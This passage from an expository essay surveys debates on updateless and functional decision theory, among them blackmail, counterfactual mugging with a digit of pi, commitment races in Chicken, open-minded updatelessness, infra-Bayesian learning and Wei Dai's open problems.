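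Even an updateless agent would usually pay. Suppose that the blackmailer demands one dollar, that ruin costs a million dollars, and that he makes the threat if and only if he expects payment, which he predicts correctly with probability $r$. A policy of refusing loses $1{,}000{,}000(1-r)$ dollars on average, and a policy of paying loses $r$ dollars. Refusing is better only if $r$ is above about 0.999999. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time, refusing loses 10,000 dollars on average and paying loses 99 cents.

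Schwarz accepts that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other would accept. He also asks what it means for followers of functional decision theory to do better. Those who pay do better among people who have already received the threat, but those known to refuse may do better among all the people a blackmailer might consider. An engineer who wanted to build an agent with a successful life would care about the second comparison, but her choice of design would depend on the environment. She would not build a follower of functional decision theory, for example, if somebody punished all of them.

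Demski answers that in a decision tree with one player, "better" means higher expected utility under the prior. Payoffs in such a tree depend on what the agent does at each information set, so nobody can punish her for the theory behind her choices. This makes the claim precise but narrower. A planning-optimal policy does best by definition, and Schwarz can grant that without agreeing that the agent should follow it after receiving the threat.

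Schwarz adds that an engineer could instead build agents who resist blackmail by changing what they care about. A proud man who would rather ruin his blackmailer than give in will refuse under CDT, and blackmailers will avoid him. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, each gets one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and her sister gets ten. A twin who cares equally about both sentences never does worse by staying silent. Such changes would not make a causal agent take one box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems almost never arise.

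His strangest case concerns a man deciding whether to have children. He is sure that they would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them, and he does. A causal decision theorist with the same father would stay childless and be happier.

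Suppose a childless life is worth 10, a life with children 1, and never existing 0. The man compares a policy of having children, worth 1, with a policy of not having them, worth 0, while the causal agent stays childless and gets 10. But she gets 10 only because her father followed a different theory. If father and child were both certain to reason as she does, the child would not exist. The case is still a problem for updatelessness, because its verdict depends on a prior under which the man might never have been born, and he has never been in a position to hold that prior.

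### Judging acts and judging agents

Moral philosophers distinguish the standard for right acts from a good procedure for making decisions, and MacAskill thinks that Yudkowsky and Soares conflate the two. In chess, for example, checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who used rules of thumb, such as not bringing her queen out too early. MacAskill proposes applying expected utility separately to everything we might evaluate, including acts, characters and rules. A causal decision theorist can then say that defecting is the right act in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and that the right kind of person to be is often one who cooperates.

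On this view, many of the disagreements disappear, since MacAskill could advise a friend to become someone who refuses blackmail. One disagreement remains, because the friend may follow this advice, receive a threat anyway, and ask what to do next. MacAskill then has to tell her that the right act is to pay, even though the right kind of person would refuse. Demski finds this unsatisfactory. He thinks the best procedures should follow the best policies, which should lead to the best acts. He adds that in many of the disputed problems, an agent following CDT or EDT would choose functional decision theory over her own theory if she could pick a procedure in advance.

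That last point shows that CDT doesn't recommend itself in every situation, but for the reason Parfit gave when he discussed dispositions in 1984, it doesn't show that CDT is wrong about acts.

A July 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, tries to end the dispute by conceding the word "rational" to the critics. Nearly everyone agrees that a person should bind herself in advance not to pay blackmailers if she can. She should therefore make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. If she later sees the bomb, she takes the left box out of loyalty to her earlier self. The post compares this to deciding at night to get up early and doing so in the morning despite no longer feeling like it.

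The post admits that whether anyone could keep such a commitment in front of a bomb is an empirical question. Kavka's toxin puzzle gives a reason for doubt, since a person who foresees that she will have no reason to carry out an intention may be unable to form it. A causal agent also has no reason to let her commitment cover predictions that somebody has already made, though the post replies that hardly anyone has been predicting people closely enough for this to matter. And a person who faces the bomb without having made any commitment can say that she owes her earlier self nothing. The post expresses doubt that the reframing fully succeeds, and predicts that any complete defence of taking the left box will need metaphysical claims about computations or alternative realities.

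### Choosing a prior

An updating agent can start from her current beliefs, but an updateless agent also needs to know what she believed at some earlier point, or what she should have believed.

MacAskill worried that an updateless agent would be stuck with her old opinions. Suppose she once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He suggested that, judged by her prior, she should still order avocado. Demski pointed out that this is a misunderstanding, because her best policy under the prior is to order whichever she turns out to like, just as the walker's best policy was to follow the forecast.

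The prior matters much more in the case of the bomb. One commenter thought it more likely that the agent is misinformed about the predictor than that the predictor made a mistake. Suppose she gives probability $z$ to a prankster who leaves the same note and puts a bomb in the left box whatever she would do, and that she would pay up to ten million dollars to avoid burning to death. A policy of taking the left box loses about $10{,}000{,}000z$ dollars on average, while a policy of taking the right box still loses about 100 dollars. Taking the left box is better only if $z$ is below about one in 100,000. Hardly anyone would trust a note that much, so a real person who followed UDT would almost certainly pay the 100 dollars, though MacAskill can still stipulate that the agent trusts the note.

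The same calculation shows that an agent's choice can depend heavily on a small probability she fixed long ago. Ordinary evidence can make up for a poor prior, as it does in Dai's urn, where only the runs that match the agent's observations affect her answer. But in counterfactual mugging, her choice also depends on a branch that she has already ruled out, and she never lowers its weight. If she gave that branch too much weight at the start, she will keep losing money as a result.

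### A digit of pi instead of a coin

In 2009, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* replaced the coin flip with the parity of a digit of pi. Omega tells the agent that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks her for 100 dollars. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given her 10,000 dollars, provided that she would have paid after an even digit.

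An agent who has not calculated the digit might give odd and even a probability of one half each and pay, as she did with the coin. But the digit could not have been odd. Standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so a standard prior rules out an odd digit, however early she adopts it. For her to pay, her prior must leave some mathematics uncertain, and she has to decide how much.

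| What she has worked out when she fixes her prior | Probability that the digit is odd | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the digit | 0.5 | $4,950 |
| A rough calculation that suggests it is even | 0.01 | $1 |
| The digit itself | 0 | −$100 |

She should pay if the probability of an odd digit is above 1/101. That probability depends on how long she has been thinking, and there is no natural point at which to fix it, as there is before a coin toss, when everyone would agree on one half. She can't go back to knowing no mathematics, because she needs some to compare the policies. But the more she uses, the more likely she is to settle the question she was supposed to leave open.

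It is also unclear what Omega has to find out. Nesov suggests that Omega finds the step in the agent's program that checks whether the digit is odd, reverses the result, and observes what the altered program does. One commenter asked how this would work if Omega used the number 0 instead of a digit of pi. There seems to be no fact about what an agent would do if 0 were odd, so the result would depend on how Omega chose to alter the program. Nesov answered that the two cases differ in degree, since a program may use the parity of 0 in many places, whereas all its information about a remote digit can come from one calculation.

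Omega could avoid the surgery by telling a simulated agent that the digit is even. This test has a definite result unless the agent checks the digit. If the digit is odd, her calculation will show that it is odd, so nothing determines what she would have done after verifying that it was even. A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* makes this point about a version in which the agent verifies the digit herself.

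The post gives a reason to treat digits like coins anyway. Suppose a program has to write a successor that will face Omega. The program cannot calculate the millionth digit of pi, but the successor will be able to. Deciding whether the successor should pay amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. If the program thinks odd and even are equally likely, it will accept the bet and write a successor that pays even after calculating that the digit is even. An agent who updates on mathematics thus has a motive to build agents who don't. But the argument gives an agent who has already worked out the digit no reason to pay.

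Researchers have tried to construct priors that leave mathematical statements uncertain. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes one attempt at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The method assigns each complete theory, even an inconsistent one, a quality between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the theory satisfies a randomly chosen consistency requirement. A statement then gets the quality of the highest-quality theory that contains it. The researchers had trouble evaluating what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

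*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) introduces a more successful approach by asking for the $10^{100}$th digit of pi. Logical induction assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, and improves those probabilities as it runs. Demski considers it a major advance because it keeps many virtues of ordinary probabilities without requiring certainty about everything that follows from what one knows. But it produces a set of probabilities for each stage of thinking, and an updateless agent still has to choose the stage from which she plans.

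### Commitment and the value of information

According to Good's theorem, free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent who updates. The theorem fails when other people respond to what she would do with the information. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Martín Soto (2024) argues that an updateless agent still faces this conflict between learning and commitment and has to settle it with her prior.

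The game of Chicken provides an example. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare or swerve. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Alice's first:

| | The other driver dares | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Alice dares | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |
| Alice swerves | 1, 3 | 2, 2 |

In a version from *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), the other driver moves first but perfectly predicts Alice's response. If she would swerve on seeing him dare, he dares and she gets 1. If she would dare whatever he did, he swerves and she gets 3. But he might be a reckless driver who always dares. If she gives this probability $c$, a policy of always daring is worth $3(1-c)$ and swerving when he dares is worth 1, so always daring is better if $c$ is below 2/3.

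Suppose that $c$ is 0.1. Alice commits to daring, and then sees the other driver dare. She now knows that he is reckless, since a predictor would have swerved, and she drives into him anyway. By ignoring what she sees, she gains 2 whenever she meets a predictor and loses 1 whenever she meets a reckless driver. If nine in ten drivers were reckless, her policy would earn 0.3 on average instead of 1.

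Yudkowsky replied to Soto that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. She responds to news as her earlier self would have wanted, so knowing more cannot set her against her own plan. Soto agrees but is concerned with how far her actions should depend on what she learns. If they depend on it, she can respond better to drivers like the reckless one, but others can exploit her responses. No rule independent of her beliefs determines how much her actions should depend on what she learns, and agents with different priors will settle on different amounts.

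Soto argues that the agent can't avoid the problem by waiting to decide which information to use. If her later decision draws on everything she has learned by then, a predictor can exploit that decision too. If it doesn't, she has already made the commitment.

One commenter on Soto's post suggested a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of her own calculations but not on her observations. She would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and could still cooperate in the more common problems. She would refuse to pay in the version with a digit of pi, a loss the commenter was willing to accept. Soto doubts that there is a sharp line between calculation and observation, and notes that other agents might still try to profit from what the agent calculates. The compromise does clearly help with the worry about where to plan from, because the agent can use all the mathematics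 she knows and needs a prior only over observations.

### Possibilities nobody had thought of

Alice could also have failed to think of reckless drivers at all. She would then have committed to daring, expecting every driver to swerve, and would be surprised to see one coming straight at her. Bayes' rule can't help her, because she gave no probability to what has happened. Her plan may not help either, because it rests on a list of possibilities she now knows is incomplete.

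Under *open-minded updatelessness*, she replaces her original prior with the one she should have had, which includes the new possibility, and follows the policy that is best under it. She still doesn't update on having seen the other driver dare. If she decides that she should have given reckless drivers a probability of 0.8, she swerves, because a policy of always daring would have been worth only 0.6. If she decides on 0.5, that policy would have been worth 1.5, so she keeps going and crashes.

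A predictor can exploit this. Suppose he knows that seeing him dare would make Alice think of reckless drivers, and that she would then choose 0.8 and swerve. He dares, and she gets 1 instead of the 3 she would have received if she had been too stubborn to reconsider. The post shows that no rule can always both follow the best policy under the revised prior and prevent this kind of exploitation. It argues for accepting some exploitation, because an agent who never reconsiders may act on a view of the world that she now knows is badly incomplete.

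This is a sensible way to repair a foolish commitment, but Alice must still use her judgement to choose the new prior. One suggestion is to add the new possibility while keeping the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. Critics object that a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones. Soto thinks that open-mindedness does not resolve his conflict, because an agent must still decide how open to be. A defender replied on his page that if Alice knows of specific ways others might exploit her openness, she can include them in the revised prior, under which the best policy may be to stop revising.

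### Two planners on one road

Alice had an advantage over the driver who could predict her, because he adjusted to her policy. If both drivers are updateless and choose their policies independently, neither has this advantage.

Suppose Alice and Bob each think there is a 0.8 probability that the other driver will give way to a firm commitment. Committing to daring then seems worth 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to each of them, while a policy of giving way seems worth only 1, since an opponent who foresees it will dare. Both commit to daring, and they crash. Each followed the best policy under their own prior and got 0, when each could have got 2 if both had swerved.

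UDT1.1 solves Dai's game of choosing different letters because both copies have the same program and the same aims, so they arrive at the same map from inputs to outputs. If Alice were certain that Bob ran her program on the same input, she would compare a payoff of 2 if both swerve with 0 if both dare, and she would swerve. Two people with different priors or aims share no single ranking of pairs of policies, so they face an ordinary game with several equilibria, and each driver wants the one in which the other swerves.

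Thinking longer does not always help an agent, because the other side may commit first. If Bob will give way to a driver who never swerves, Alice wants to become such a driver. But Bob can reason the same way about her, so he also has a motive to commit to never swerving, and to do so before she does. *Open-minded updatelessness* quotes a description of such commitment races, in which each side has a reason to bind itself before it has thought things through. An agent who commits early may not have considered what the other side would regard as fair, and two agents who both do this can end up with incompatible demands.

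Soto attributes to Yudkowsky the view that very intelligent agents would find a way to avoid such outcomes, but he is not convinced. A Go player that becomes more intelligent finds it easier to beat a human, but not to beat a copy of itself, because the copy has improved as well. Soto thinks bargaining may be similar, since cleverer agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to get a larger share.

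Updateless agents can cooperate with each other and still do worse than causal agents in the same population. Wei Dai's September 2023 post *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who meet in random pairs to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma and cannot tell which type they are facing. Suppose 90% are updateless, and use the earlier payoffs of 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects. The updateless agents reason that they will all make the same choice. Cooperating is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to each of them, while defecting would be worth 1, so they cooperate. A causal agent defects and gets an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

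No updateless agent in this population could do better by choosing differently, because the others would choose the same way. But someone adding a single new agent would do better to add one that follows causal decision theory. Schwarz's question about what "faring better" means therefore arises even when nobody directly punishes agents for following a particular theory.

### What would have been different

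All these calculations assume that the agent knows what depends on her choice. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may simulate her, but MacAskill notes that he could use cruder methods. Suppose Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two, and he only asks where she comes from. He isn't running anything like her decision procedure, so functional decision theory seems to recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting people work this way, and that the theory therefore fails to give the one-box answer that was supposed to count in its favor.

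Demski accepts part of this and would take both boxes against some weak predictors. But he suggests that even a crude prediction could depend slightly on her reasoning. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots grew up with the same fairy tale, which influences how they think about boxes. If she decided differently, they might too, and the statistics the predictor relies on would change. With the usual prizes, taking one box is better if it raises the probability of finding the million by more than 0.1 percentage points, though it is unclear how one would establish whether it does.

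MacAskill also doubts that there is a fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign whenever ours doesn't, and omits it whenever ours does. If the sign means what it means to us, the calculator works out the sum and then negates it. If people there use the sign to mark positive numbers, it does exactly what ours does. Nothing inside the machine determines which description is correct, so whether an agent shares a procedure with her predictor may depend on how we interpret them. Demski replies that probabilities in a decision problem are also partly a matter of judgement, and that anyone who thinks minds are computations needs an account of when two systems compute the same thing. He concedes that the extra indeterminacy is a disadvantage.

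Schwarz's deeper objection is that in ordinary mathematics, anything follows from supposing that a function has an output it does not have. If the function recommends taking one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars. An agent could avoid this by not drawing all the consequences, but then her probabilities would no longer obey the standard rules. She also needs to know what to hold fixed, for instance whether the function would still give the same advice in other problems.

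He wonders why she does not simply suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box. Such agents exist, so this is an ordinary supposition. It would work well enough in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor responds to what kind of agent she is. But she would still have to say whether she could infer anything from it about a twin with a separate origin.

Demski's main reply is that causal decision theorists face a similar difficulty. They too need to know what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and they usually take a description of causes as given. If the physical world follows mathematical laws, supposing a different act in the same circumstances may also mean supposing something mathematically false. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because people can learn about causes by experiment, while nobody can run an experiment in which a function has a different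 output. Demski thinks this difference is smaller than it looks, because a robot that repeatedly played against an exact simulation of itself might easily conclude that it controlled both players.

### Learning to act without updating

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel address the question of learning with infra-Bayesianism, a theory they introduced in 2020. Their agent has a set of hypotheses instead of a single prior, and values a policy by its lowest expected payoff across the set, like the agent who faced Ellsberg's urn. The agent at the urn planned to guess blue but wanted to guess amber after learning that the ball was not green. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids this reversal because she records what she would have received in the cases she has ruled out. Like Machina's agent, she still counts the prize for green, so she guesses blue as she planned.

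The theory handles predictors without asking what would follow from a mathematical falsehood. In Newcomb's problem, the agent considers one hypothesis in which the predictor expected her to take one box and filled it, and another in which he expected her to take both and left it empty. If her action contradicts the prediction in a hypothesis, the theory gives that hypothesis an unlimited payoff, so it can never be the worst case. The worst remaining case is worth $1,000,000 if she takes one box and $1,000 if she takes both, so she takes one.

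This method works only if a wrong hypothesis has some chance of being contradicted. Suppose that the predictor is perfect in the version with two transparent boxes. One hypothesis is that he expected her to take both boxes on seeing the million, and so left the box empty. She cannot show what she would have done with a full box if she sees an empty one, so this hypothesis is not ruled out even if her policy is to take one box. Both policies then have a worst case of 1,000 dollars, and the theory gives her no reason to prefer the better one. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, she could contradict the hypothesis on one of those occasions, so she chooses the better policy.

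A theory of learning can therefore produce an updateless choice, at least where the agent sometimes reaches the situations that the predictor asks about. This result offers little support for taking the left box in MacAskill's case, because an agent whose policy was to take it would see a bomb only about once in $10^{24}$ trials, far too rarely for anyone to learn from experience what the policy leads to.

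### Wei Dai's doubts

In his 2023 post, Dai wrote that he was no longer sure UDT was even on the right track. He thought its supporters might have interested more philosophers by presenting it as a source of new puzzles, when others saw only a choice between causal and evidential theories. His list of seven open problems includes commitment races, how to define logical consequences, and the difficulty of ignoring what one has calculated. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them.

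The first problem on the list concerns people who care only about themselves. UDT assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which do not mark any one person as "me". Suppose that in the bomb case the predictor's simulation is conscious, and the agent cannot tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she has chosen, so the choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, the left box kills her. A person who cares only about what happens to herself therefore takes the right box. UDT cannot represent her aim, because it requires her to care about the real person even when she might be the simulation.

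A commenter replied that before opening her eyes, even this selfish person would want to bind herself to taking the left box, but she has already opened them without doing so. Another response is to give her fixed preferences about particular people, settled before she knows which of them she is. She could then follow UDT, but she would no longer be selfish in the ordinary sense. As with Strotz's wine owner, it is also unclear why her earlier preferences should override her later ones.

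Dai has a similar worry about copies. In Armstrong's theory, the odds that copies accept depend on what they care about, which turns a question about belief into one about preference. Dai asks whether this is correct and where such preferences would come from.

He also doubts how much of the theory people can use. An agent that can read its own source code can treat the connection between its choice and someone else's as a well-defined mathematical problem. A person deciding whether to vote may suspect that thousands of others will decide as she does for the same reasons, but she has no source code to inspect and cannot prove how many of their votes depend on the same reasoning as hers.
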